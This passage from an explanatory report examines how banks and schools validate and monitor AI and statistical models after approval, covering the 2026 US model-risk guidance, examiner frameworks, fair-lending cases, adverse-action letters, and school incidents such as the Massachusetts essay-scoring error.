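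On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In a November article, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree. The Pentagon's exclusion stands in the meantime. The California ruling doesn't require civilian agencies to use Claude again. Any that return to Anthropic's own platform will have to test a newer model than the Sonnet 4.5 that StateChat used.

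## Banks: what supervisors ask for and what banks do

In 2011, US regulators published detailed guidance on how banks should check their models. On 17 April 2026, they replaced it with a shorter version, which banks can depart from without criticism. The new guidance covers credit and fraud scores but not generative AI, so banks have to rely on their general duty to manage risk for the language-model tools that suppliers replace every year or so.

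### The 2011 guidance

Model risk management is how banks list, validate, monitor and control their models. For 15 years, the standard account of it was the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers call SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's accompanying letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), applied the guidance to every bank the Federal Reserve supervises, according to the bank's size and complexity.

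The regulators defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A model can cause harm if it contains errors or if people misuse it. For example, a bank that scores small businesses with a model built for credit cards is misusing it, even if the model works well for cards.

Validation was to begin before a model's first use and continue afterwards. It had three parts:

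| Part | What the bank does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Reviews the design, data and assumptions | Asks whether a model built on salaried borrowers suits self-employed ones |
| Ongoing monitoring | Checks inputs and code, compares the model with others, and studies overrides | Investigates when its own score and a credit bureau's score start to disagree |
| Outcomes analysis | Compares predictions with results | Compares 43 predicted defaults with 86 actual ones |

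Back-testing, one form of outcomes analysis, compares a model's forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers didn't use to build the model. The bank works out in advance what range of results would be consistent with the forecast. If 1,000 borrowers each have a 4% chance of default, the bank should expect 40 defaults, and the number should fall between about 28 and 52 in 19 years out of 20. The bank should investigate if there are 70. But this range is only right if borrowers default independently. When a large local employer closes, many default together, so a realistic range would be wider.

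Because outcomes can take years to arrive, the regulators also wanted banks to supplement back-testing with "early warning" measures that start soon after launch, such as the early arrears described above.

Banks also had to analyse overrides. Suppose loan officers approve 200 applicants whom the model would refuse, and their average predicted risk of default is 15%, which implies 30 defaults. If only 12 default, the officers are probably using information that the model lacks, such as a signed job offer. The Federal Reserve and OCC treated overrides that consistently improve results as a sign that the model needs revision.

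Banks were to review each model at least once a year and to validate any material changes. The annual review could just confirm earlier work. If an adjusted model didn't outperform the original on real outcomes, the bank was to assume that the new version needed more work before replacing the original.

The guiding principle was "effective challenge", critical analysis by people with the incentive, competence and influence to get a model changed. The regulators doubted that a model's users could provide this on their own, because people rarely question results that benefit them. For example, a lending team that earns bonuses for loan volume has little reason to complain about a model that approves too many people.

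Each model had an owner in the business who was accountable for its use and performance, much like the tool owner described earlier. Separate risk-control staff had the authority to restrict the model's use, and internal auditors checked whether this arrangement worked. The bank kept an inventory of its models, with the names of the people responsible and the dates of past and planned validations.

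The same principles applied to models from suppliers. A bank had to get evidence from the supplier about how the model worked, how it had performed in tests and where it might fail. It then had to monitor the model against its own outcomes, because a score that works for a national lender may fail for a bank whose borrowers are mostly farmers. It also needed a plan in case the supplier withdrew the model.

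### What changed in April 2026

The new text is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC. The table draws on both texts and on a comparison by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | Any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to produce estimates | Only "complex" methods, not simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
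| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review | At least once a year | No set frequency |
| Accountability | An owner for each model, and specific duties for the board | Clear roles, but no mention of a model owner or board duties |
| Suppliers' models | Evidence from the supplier, monitoring against the bank's own outcomes, and a contingency plan | Understanding the model and monitoring its results |
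| Departing from the guidance | Formally allowed, but the text referred to "supervisory expectations" | No criticism from examiners |

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

Much of the advice on monitoring remains, in more general terms. Monitoring still means checking whether a model performs as expected when products, customers or markets change, and banks should have procedures for dealing with problems. How often they monitor depends on the model, the available data and the model's materiality, which combines its purpose with its effect on business decisions. A bank may only need to list an immaterial model, monitor its performance and notice if its use becomes more important.

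Lighter checks on low-impact models could save a lot of work. If a bank spends 40 hours a year reviewing each of its 500 models, the reviews take 20,000 hours. If 300 of those models have little effect, checking them less thoroughly could free most of the 12,000 hours spent on them for the other 200. The risk is that nobody notices when a minor model becomes a major one, for example because a second department starts using it to set prices.

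The regulators acknowledge that a bank may not receive the code, data or method behind a supplier's model. They still consider it sound practice to validate the model, monitor it and compare its outputs with outcomes. Sullivan & Cromwell advise banks that depend heavily on outside models to think carefully before dropping their contingency plans. The retirement dates in the previous section support that advice.

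Under a footnote to the promise not to criticise banks, regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. Forvis Mazars' *FinReg Focus* describes a separate rule on when examiners may issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank must correct and present to its board. Examiners can issue one before a problem is serious enough for enforcement. So if a bank never compares predicted with actual defaults, an examiner can't object simply because SR 26-2 recommends the comparison. The examiner would have to show that the omission broke the law or met the rule's test for a risk to the bank.

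The current guidance on model risk may give banks less reason to look for errors that mainly harm customers, although consumer and fair-lending laws still apply. In 2011, the regulators defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences", including damage to a bank's reputation. The 2026 definition refers only to "adverse financial consequences". If a credit model wrongly refuses 200 reliable borrowers, the bank loses some interest, but those people could be unable to buy a car or a house.

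### Which tools the guidance covers

The definition draws some odd lines between the tools a bank might use.

| Tool | Covered by the 2026 guidance? |
|---|---|
| Statistical model that predicts default | Yes |
| Machine-learning fraud score | Yes |
| Fixed rule that blocks any payment over $10,000 to a new account | No |
| Chatbot that answers questions about fees | No |
| AI agent that moves money between accounts | No |
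| Credit score that uses an income figure a language model has read from payslips | The score is covered, but the language model isn't |

The payslip reader is the hardest case. Suppose the supplier updates its language model, and the reader starts to treat annual bonuses as monthly pay for 30 of every 1,000 applicants. The credit model hasn't changed, but it now underestimates the risk of lending to those applicants. The bank might find the error if it checks the quality of the credit model's inputs, which the guidance recommends during testing. The guidance doesn't recommend testing the payslip reader itself.

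The 2011 definition required a model's output to be quantitative. It probably covered this tool, which produces a number, but it didn't cover a chatbot that produces only text. In a footnote to the 2011 guidance, however, supervisors asked banks to put such qualitative methods through "a rigorous control process". The exclusion of generative AI therefore matters most for language models that produce scores or estimates, and less for ordinary chatbots.

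### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced its AI framework for examiners on 4 November 2026. The section on risk tiers described how the framework classifies uses of AI. The framework's 16 components include governance, testing, performance monitoring, and third-party and vendor risk. The OCC disclosed that it used AI to help prepare the document and that a person reviewed, edited and approved it. The agency expects to revise the framework regularly as the technology changes.

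Morrison Foerster reports that the measures, alert thresholds and escalation procedures a bank uses to monitor a tool's performance may depend on the tool's potential consequences, its autonomy, how much its outputs vary and how fast it changes. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

Averages can hide those rare events. Suppose a bank's assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month, and an update raises its accuracy from 95% to 96%, which means 1,000 fewer wrong answers. But the new version also shows five customers someone else's account balance. If staff read a random sample of 1,000 conversations, they have only about a 5% chance of seeing any of the five. An automatic check that compares every account number in an answer with the customer's own would be much more likely to catch them.

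The OCC groups third-party risk with testing, documentation and internal audit as evidence that a bank's controls still work. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may consider its reliance on outside models, or on models that change continuously, when deciding how extensive, frequent and independent its checks should be. A bank may also reconsider privacy when the model or its provider changes, and report to its managers any significant changes and concentrations, such as 12 tools that all depend on one model company.

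Almost all of these are things a bank "may" do. The framework doesn't create expectations for banks, as Newsroom America reports, and examiners are to tailor their reviews to the importance of each use. The framework shows a bank what an examiner might ask, but not what answer would be good enough. For instance, it doesn't require a bank to retest a chatbot within a set number of days after an update.

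In April, the OCC said the three agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Regulators use such requests to gather views before deciding on new guidance or rules. By early December there was no clear sign that they had issued it.

Banks that want something closer to a checklist can use an AI risk management framework for financial services, which the US Treasury planned to release in February 2026. It adapts NIST's general framework and includes a questionnaire on how far a bank has adopted AI, a table of risks and controls, a user guidebook and a reference guide to control objectives (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). A partnership of financial executives, federal and state regulators and others developed it.

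### The state examiners' playbook

State regulators went further than the April guidance. On 16 September 2026, their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, released an AI framework for state examiners. It covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the framework contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

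State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape. Most of these banks are far below the $30 billion at which the federal guidance becomes most relevant. The state playbook also covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). A small state bank with a language-model assistant may therefore get more specific questions from its state examiner than from its federal one.

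By November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and telling banks how they expected them to document their use of it, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026). It is too early to know whether examiners ask for test results or accept a written policy. If a bank's policy is to retest its chatbot after every update, only dated test results would show that it had done so.

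### Whether there is a gap

Critics argue that federal regulators have left out the tools that change most. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, writes that federal banking agencies spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, and that state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite. An agent can move money, and its supplier can replace the underlying model with two months' notice. The guidance does cover a bank's own model for predicting loan defaults, which cannot move money and which no supplier can replace.

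The federal regulators reply that generative and agentic AI are new and changing quickly, but that banks must still control them. A footnote to the April guidance tells banks to use their existing risk management and governance practices to decide which controls these tools need. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, tells bankers that regulators may find definitive guidance impractical, but banks still have to deal with the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need to make sure these systems operate safely.

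The regulators are right that detailed rules can go out of date. The annual review in the 2011 guidance suits a credit model that stays the same for years but, as the previous section showed, is too slow for many language-model tools. Some other rules would stay useful whatever kind of AI a bank used. Regulators could expect a bank to run its own test cases before and after every supplier update, keep the results, and have a second model or enough staff ready. The 2011 guidance already contained versions of all these ideas.

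General duties also leave more to each bank's judgement. Suppose two banks use the same assistant. One tests every update on 400 questions, and the other relies on the supplier's assurance. Both could claim to follow their own risk management practices, and an examiner who wanted to criticise the second bank would have no written standard to cite. The lack of a standard matters most at banks with weak practices, which are also the least likely to set one themselves.

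### Supervision in the UK

The UK has no separate AI rules for banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, has principles for model risk management that took effect in May 2024. They cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage when a model performs badly. They apply to the mostly large banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need.

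These principles are stricter than the new US guidance in some ways. Each bank must make a senior manager responsible for its model risk framework. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying parts of the framework to complex rule-based systems that materially affect decisions, whereas the US regulators exclude fixed rules.

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance, which it said exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The Bank of England denied this. The existing principles, the FCA's live testing and the rules on senior managers support the Bank's answer, since each applies to AI or helps firms test it.

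The committee's criticism is more convincing about what the rules mean in practice. Even with the FCA's examples of good and poor practice, described earlier, a manager may know that the rules apply to a chatbot but not how often to test it.

### What surveys show about practice

The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 118 financial firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published in November 2024. Three-quarters of the firms used AI. A third of all uses came from third parties, up from 17% in the 2022 survey. 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. The regulators attributed the partial understanding mainly to the use of third-party models.

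Most of the firms (84%) reported having someone accountable for their approach to AI. About 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

The firms reported these figures themselves. The 118 firms included insurers and other companies as well as banks, and they weren't a random sample. A firm with an accountable executive may still never compare a tool's results with a baseline. The survey is also two years old, and agents have become much more capable since then. The survey still shows that many firms knew they didn't fully understand tools they were already using, which makes it harder for them to predict what a supplier's update will do.

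Evidence on small US banks is mostly anecdotal. In Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks*, one interviewee says community banks are only starting to use AI. They use tools such as Copilot, Claude and ChatGPT to summarise emails and draft documents, and some use AI to report changes to customer files. The interviewee thinks agents might eventually move money for customers, but believes the industry isn't ready for the risk and needs a way to accredit outside companies' agents. If this is typical, most small banks' current uses would belong in a low-risk tier, although an incorrect report on customer files could hide a fraudulent change of address.

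### Two lenders under outside scrutiny

Surveys can't show how a particular model treats applicants. The most detailed public evidence of this comes from Upstart, a US company whose lending model uses education and employment as well as credit history. The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, claimed that graduates of some minority-serving colleges would pay more for Upstart loans. Upstart then agreed in 2020 with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

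The monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants less often than white applicants, by enough to justify searching for a fairer model. The monitor then looked for models that would narrow the difference and still predict default well. Upstart and the monitor couldn't agree on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up for a fairer model, and the final report didn't resolve the question.

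Part of this disagreement is about measurement. If a fairer model appears 0.2 percentage points less accurate but the margin of error is 0.5 points, the bank can't tell whether it is less accurate. If the difference is two points, the bank has to decide how much money it is willing to lose to treat applicants more equally. A bank could avoid some of the argument by deciding, before it sees the alternative models, how much accuracy it is willing to give up.

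The Upstart monitorship is unusually good evidence because outsiders had access to a real model and published their findings. But Upstart agreed to it voluntarily, so lenders with worse models may never go through one. The monitor also focused on fair lending, not on whether the model became less accurate over time.

In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with another lender, the student-loan company Earnest. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for unequal effects and that one model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. The allegations also included problems with the reasons Earnest gave to people it refused.

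An input such as a college's default rate can look sensible in an accuracy test. If 15% of borrowers from one college default and 5% from another, the rate helps to predict who will repay. But it also lowers the score of an applicant from the first college who has never missed a payment. A bank that monitored only defaults would see no reason to remove the input. The bank would find the problem by comparing approval rates between groups, with and without the input.

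The settlement required Earnest to set up written policies, governance and regular testing for its models. It shows that a state can act against a nonbank lender that federal bank examiners would not routinely inspect. The allegations never went to trial, so they are weaker evidence than a court's findings would be, and one settlement can't show how common untested lending models are.

### Thin evidence on fraud tools

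There is very little public evidence on how well banks maintain their fraud models. Banks have good reason to keep detection rates secret, since criminals could use them to choose targets. Examiners' findings are usually confidential too. Most published results, including the before-and-after comparison for FraudFox described earlier, come from the tools' developers.

The UK's Payment Systems Regulator has published figures for the largest banks on payments that criminals tricked customers into making. The figures allow comparisons between banks, but they don't show how much of the difference is due to the banks' fraud models. A bank with low losses may have a better model, more careful customers or staff who make more phone calls before releasing a payment.

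To judge whether a bank maintains its fraud model, an outsider would need at least the share of fraud the model missed, the number of honest customers it blocked, and the dates of major changes to it. Suppose that after an update, fraud losses fall by 20% but the number of honest payments blocked rises from 4,000 to 8,000 a month. Someone who saw only the losses would call the update a success and miss the harm to the additional customers whose payments were blocked.

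### Reasons for refusing credit

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons, or to tell them that they can ask for these. The removal of the effects test in July 2026 did not end this duty. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary on the regulation suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. If the lender used a credit score from a bureau, it generally also has to disclose the score and the main factors behind it.

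The commentary accepts several methods for choosing the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor in the model with the average for people whose total score was at or just above the cut-off. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons.

A model update can make those reasons wrong even when the decision stays the same. Suppose a lender's cut-off is 600 points, and an applicant scores 490 under the old model and 480 under the new one.

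| Factor | Old model: average / applicant | Shortfall | New model: average / applicant | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt compared with income | 150 / 90 | 60 | 140 / 125 | 15 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 100 / 60 | 40 | 60 / 50 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | 130 / 115 | 15 | 180 / 105 | 75 |
| Payment history | 220 / 225 | None | 220 / 200 | 20 |
| Total | 600 / 490 | | 600 / 480 | |

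The old model's main reasons for refusing the applicant are too much debt and too many recent enquiries, while the new model's are a short credit history and missed payments. If the lender updates the model but not the software that writes its letters, the letter will still give debt and enquiries as the reasons. The applicant might then spend a year paying their debt down to the average. This would add only 15 points, and the lender would refuse them again with a score of 495.

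None of the usual checks would reveal this, because the approval rate, the defaults and the differences between groups depend on the decisions, which are the same whatever the letter contains. The applicant can't see the points and may assume they still have too much debt.

A lender can test for the problem by keeping a set of refused applications and recalculating the reasons for refusal after each update. It can then set each factor named in the letter to the average and see how much the applicant's score improves. A small gain suggests that the letter names the wrong factors. In the example, changing the two factors in the outdated letter adds 25 points, while changing the true ones adds 95.

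Complex models make it harder to explain why an applicant was refused, because the effect of one factor can depend on another. A short credit history, for example, might matter only for applicants with high debts. Two reasonable methods of explaining the model can then produce different reasons for the same refusal, so the lender should choose one and record why. If it later changes methods, it should check that it doesn't mistake the resulting shift in reasons for a change in applicants. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, and in 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told them that they couldn't use a model if it prevented them from giving specific ones.

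Using a language-model tool to write the letters creates another risk. The tool might turn "length of credit history" into "you have not managed credit responsibly", which is a different reason, or add a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. The lender can reduce this risk by letting the tool choose only from approved sentences, each linked to a factor in the score. The April guidance on model risk excludes such a tool, but the letter must still comply with Regulation B.

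The rules differ in Europe. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used in an automated decision about them. Providing only a complex formula doesn't meet that standard. An outdated explanation would also fail, because it describes a procedure the lender no longer uses. In the UK, a lender that refuses someone credit because of information from a credit bureau must tell them so and name the bureau, and data protection law adds rights when no person was meaningfully involved in the decision.

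## Schools: AI policies and what happens after a tool is approved

US school districts mostly decide for themselves which AI tools to buy and whether to check them again later. Nearly all of their known checks happen before the purchase. In banking, by contrast, examiners can ask how a credit model has performed since launch.

### How a district approves a tool

Before a school can use an AI tool, the vendor usually has to sign an agreement about pupils' data, fill in a security questionnaire and pass the district's legal, privacy and security reviews, according to *Schools Spend Billions on AI, But Struggle to Figure Out What's Worth Buying* (Sequeira, 2026). Some districts also try the tool in classrooms. The table shows what each check would reveal about an essay grader.

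| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data agreement | Which pupil data the company may collect, share or use for training | Whether the marks are right |
| Security questionnaire | How the company protects accounts and stored essays | Whether the grader treats short essays fairly |
| Legal and privacy review | Whether the contract complies with the law | Whether the grader still works as described next term |
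| Classroom trial | How the present version works with real pupils | How the next version will work |

A district may learn about some supplier updates as a side effect of its privacy agreement. If the agreement lists everyone who handles pupils' data, the product company would have to tell the district when it moves its grader to a different model company, because pupils' essays then go to a new firm. The district has no right under the agreement to be told when the same model company replaces its model, even though the marks may change just as much.

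A trial provides better evidence about a tool's outputs. Sumner County in Tennessee tried Coursemojo, a reading tool, for five days in one sixth-grade classroom and then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms, which left the other half for comparison. Trials can also reveal problems that no questionnaire covers. Janice Mak of Arizona State University told Sequeira about a middle school teacher who was piloting an AI tool and noticed that it unfairly penalised or misread pupils still learning English.

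Some AI never goes through approval. In *Hand in Hand*, a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) found that 24% of teachers had seen AI added automatically to a tool they already used. A district may have approved that tool years earlier, before it had any AI.

At a conference session that Education Week (2026) covered, leaders from a Wisconsin district with 1,000 pupils and a Florida district with 206,000 discussed how hard it was to track which AI tools their schools were using or piloting. Instructure, which sells the Canvas learning platform, found that districts had access to an average of 3,001 digital tools, but pupils and staff used an average of only four. Chicago's school district began blocking unapproved AI products from its network in December 2025, but blocking can't stop an approved product from gaining a new AI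 feature.

### Policies and monitoring plans

A policy on pupils' use of AI covers, for example, whether they may use a chatbot for homework and how they must acknowledge it. A monitoring plan for an AI essay grader would specify who compares its marks with teachers' marks, how often, on which essays, and how far agreement must drop before the school stops using it. A school can have a pupil policy without a monitoring plan, and many surveys cover only the policy.

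Rules for staff fall between safeguards and monitoring. A rule that teachers must read every essay before accepting a mark proposed by an AI tool is a safeguard, but it becomes monitoring only if someone tracks how often teachers change the marks.

A school's cheating policy may specify punishments in detail without telling anyone to check the software it uses to detect AI-written essays. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1% of honest essays. If pupils hand in 3,000 honest essays a term, the school will wrongly suspect about 30 of them. If an update raises the rate to 3%, that becomes 90. *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace* (eSchool News, 2026) reports that half of the students in a 2025 survey worried about being falsely accused of using AI to cheat.

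### What education authorities ask for

Pennsylvania's *Rigorous Evaluation of AI Tools* advises schools to look beyond privacy and examine whether a tool is associated with better learning, whether pupils participate more in class, and whether it helps all groups of pupils. Schools should decide in advance what success would look like and how long to use the tool before judging it. But this would be a single assessment, and its results might no longer apply if the supplier later replaced the model.

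The Ohio Revised Code's *Artificial intelligence policy* (2025) required every school district, community school (Ohio's term for a charter school) and science and technology school in the state to adopt an AI policy by 1 July 2026. They could write their own or adopt the state's model, the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI in Education* (2025). Under the model policy, districts are to consider privacy, accessibility, cost and their teaching goals when they select a tool. Afterwards, a working group should review the policy often, including its effect on learning, but a district could do all of this without retesting the tools it had approved.

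England's Department for Education addresses suppliers more directly. In its product safety standards, *Generative AI* (2026), updated on 19 January, it expects suppliers to test new versions or models sufficiently before release. If suppliers add features or modify a product, they should review its intended purpose and point out any change in that purpose.

| Authority | What should happen after approval | Does it mention supplier updates? | Does it ask for a tool owner? |
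|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Schools judge the effect on learning after a period they choose, and people review the tool's outputs | No | No |
| Ohio | Districts review their AI policy | No | No, though pupils and staff report misuse to the superintendent or another designated person |
| England | Suppliers test new versions, handle complaints and, for tools that pupils use, log activity and alert staff to harmful content | Yes | No, only a safeguarding contact for tools that pupils use |

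The English safeguarding contact handles child protection. This person should hear within an agreed time if a pupil tells a chatbot about self-harm, but may have no authority over the contract and no reason to look at marking errors. The requirement also doesn't apply to a marking tool that only teachers use.

The standard on new versions applies to marking tools, but it concerns "safety compliance" and doesn't define sufficient testing. Under a separate standard, products should consistently perform as intended. A supplier could reasonably conclude from the two standards that it must check marking accuracy after each update. But it would not have to send schools the results or tell them about a new model that leaves the product's purpose unchanged.

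The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* proposes stronger rules for US states to adopt. Districts would have to publish yearly reports on high-risk tools, covering error rates, complaints and how often staff overrule the tool. Approval would expire after three years unless the district could show that the tool was accurate and useful. Before launch, the district would have to name who oversees the tool and who must respond if it does harm.

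### What the surveys measure

Several large surveys have asked US schools about AI. The research organisation RAND surveyed about 300 districts in autumn 2024, according to Education Week (2025). Its larger 2025 study drew on more than 16,000 people in eight groups, from pupils to district leaders, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). CoSN, an association of school technology leaders, published *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026). Campos and Singleton surveyed principals for *AI Diffusion Gaps* (2026), and *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, by Ash and Senseman, reports a Gallup survey of teachers.

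| Survey | Who answered, and when | Policies or guidance | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | About 300 districts, autumn 2024 | – | 48% of districts had trained teachers |
| RAND | Principals and district leaders, spring 2025 | 45% of principals reported a school or district policy | 35% of district leaders said their schools trained pupils |
| Campos and Singleton | 1,254 principals, December 2025 to February 2026 | 58% had no written policy on generative AI | 64% of schools had trained staff by June 2025 |
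| CoSN | 607 technology leaders, January to March 2026 | 79% had guidelines | 70% had plans or programmes to train teaching staff |
| Gallup | 2,069 public school teachers, February to March 2026 | 18% had received formal guidance | – |

The 2026 surveys asked different people about different things, so their figures on AI policies seem to conflict. CoSN counted a district as having a policy even if it had only added AI to its rules on acceptable computer use, while Campos and Singleton asked principals about a written policy on generative AI. A district may also have a policy that its principals haven't seen and its teachers have never received. In the Gallup survey, 58% of teachers had no formal or informal guidance on AI in grading.

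Campos and Singleton's sample is the easiest to assess. They invited principals from a list of more than 70,000 schools. Fewer than 2% took part, but the answers were weighted to match schools nationally. They also offered randomly chosen principals more money to respond, and the differences between types of school also appeared among those who responded because of the extra money. CoSN's figures come from technology leaders who chose to answer an emailed survey, and leaders with no guidelines may have been less willing to reply.

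Districts in poorer areas are less likely to train teachers on AI. In autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts had done so, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones. *AI Early Adopters* (Dusseault, Haderlein and colleagues, 2026) cites a later RAND survey in which the figures were 87% for high-income districts and 62% for low-income ones. Both groups had improved, but the gap had hardly narrowed. Campos and Singleton found that district size accounted for about a third of the difference between richer and poorer public schools on an index of AI policies, training and tools. Spending per pupil explained much less, which suggests that a small district's problem is partly a lack of specialised staff.

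None of these figures shows how many schools keep a baseline, retest a tool after a supplier update, have a tool owner or have withdrawn a tool because its results got worse. The CoSN figures come closest, but they concern buying. About 55% of the technology leaders said their districts required safety information from vendors, and 41% said they required information about whether a product's design was based on evidence. Only 19% said their districts' rules for adopting teaching materials and technology covered AI.

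In the CDT survey, 23% of about 800 teachers said that during the 2024–25 school year an AI system at their school had failed to work as described, treated pupils unfairly or damaged trust with the community. The share was 10% among teachers who used AI for few purposes and 38% among those who used it for many. Heavy users have more chances to see a failure, so the difference doesn't show that their tools were worse. The survey also doesn't show how many failures went unnoticed. A more useful survey would ask each district when it last tested one named tool and what it did about the result.

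### Los Angeles loses its supplier

In March 2024, the Los Angeles school district, the second largest in the US, launched "Ed", a chatbot for pupils and parents. It had agreed to pay a startup called AllHere up to $6 million. About three months later, AllHere put most of its staff on unpaid leave, and the district switched off the chatbot. By then the district had paid about $3 million. AllHere later filed for bankruptcy, and federal prosecutors charged its founder with defrauding investors by exaggerating the company's revenue and customers.

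The district could stop the chatbot, but it had no quick way to repair or replace it. When a model company announces that it will retire a model, there are weeks to test a successor, and the product company is usually there to do the work. When the product company fails, the model may still be running with nobody left to maintain the filters, instructions and links to school records. A tool owner therefore needs to know what risks come with the supplier's business model and how the supplier will reduce them, which Bellwether's *The Leading Indicator* (2026) recommends asking before purchase. For a chatbot that reminds parents about attendance, a staffed phone line may be enough.

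In July 2024, the news site The 74 reported a former AllHere engineer's allegation that Ed put pupils' personal information into prompts that didn't need it and shared those prompts with other companies, against district rules. The Federation of American Scientists goes further and says that the company misused student data. A signed data agreement can forbid this, but to find out whether it was happening, someone at the district would have had to inspect a sample of the prompts after launch. If 5% of prompts contained unnecessary names, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one.

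Most other suppliers are honest, so the fraud charges are a poor guide to them. But an honest start-up can also run out of money, and the district will still have to tell parents what happened to their children's data.

### A teacher finds a scoring error in Massachusetts

In 2025, AI gave wrong scores to about 1,400 essays on the MCAS, the Massachusetts state exams. The state's testing contractor, Cognia, used a system that scored essays by comparing them with examples people had already scored. People also read 10% of the essays to check the AI's scores.

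NBC10 Boston reported that the error came to light over the summer, when districts received preliminary results and a third-grade teacher in Lowell saw that some of her pupils' scores didn't match their essays. She told her principal, who told the district. An assistant superintendent read about 1,000 essays and found errors such as a score of zero for an essay that deserved six points out of seven. The district alerted the state, Cognia rescored the affected essays, and the state corrected the results in August. The state notified 145 districts and blamed a "temporary technical issue".

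The affected essays were about 0.2% of the roughly 750,000 that pupils wrote. If the second readers' sample of 75,000 was random, it would have included about 140 of them. If readers and the AI normally disagree on 3% of essays, or 2,250 in the sample, an extra 140 disagreements would raise the rate to only about 3.2%, which is easy to overlook.

Analyzing the same sample differently could have made the error obvious. If the error had affected only one day's scoring of 15,000 essays, that day's sample of 1,500 would have shown disagreement of about 12% instead of 3%. Investigating every gap of five points or more would also have caught the zero that should have been a six. The state has not explained the fault in enough detail to show which method would have worked best.

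The scores were corrected because the teacher could see both the essays and the scores before the results were final, and because each person she and her principal told passed the problem on. If Lowell had fixed only its own scores, pupils in the other districts would have kept wrong ones. But a process that relies on a teacher reading essays in July could easily fail. If the AI had given undeserved high marks, fewer people would have had a reason to complain.

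### False alarms from Gaggle

Gaggle sells a student-safety tool that scans pupils' school accounts. The company's staff review what the software flags and alert the school to anything that seems serious. In CoSN's survey, 38% of technology leaders said their districts used AI to monitor student safety.

The best public figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas. The Associated Press obtained the school district's records and reported in 2025 that the Gaggle software had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including more than 200 from homework. In one case, the software flagged photography students' work as nudity and removed it from their accounts. Students who had kept copies could show that the pictures were harmless.

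Whether one real concern in three alerts is acceptable depends on what follows an alert. A quiet word with a counsellor does a pupil little harm, but a visit from the police can be frightening. Officials may also disagree about what counts as a non-issue, so the figure depends on their judgement as well as the software's accuracy.

Lawrence later adjusted its settings to reduce false alarms. Changes that a school makes to its own tool need testing as much as a supplier's updates do. Suppose a district gets 120 alerts a month, 40 of them real, and new settings cut this to 60, 30 of them real. The share of real alerts rises from 33% to 50%, but the district now misses ten pupils a month whom it used to find.

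Those ten would not appear in any report. A bank can find missed fraud by reviewing random payments, but a school that reviewed random messages would have to read the private writing of pupils who had raised no concern. The school could instead run invented texts through a test account, such as 25 messages that suggest real distress and 25 essays about suicide in *Romeo and Juliet*, and repeat the test whenever the settings or the model change. This protects pupils' privacy, though invented texts may be easier to classify than real ones.

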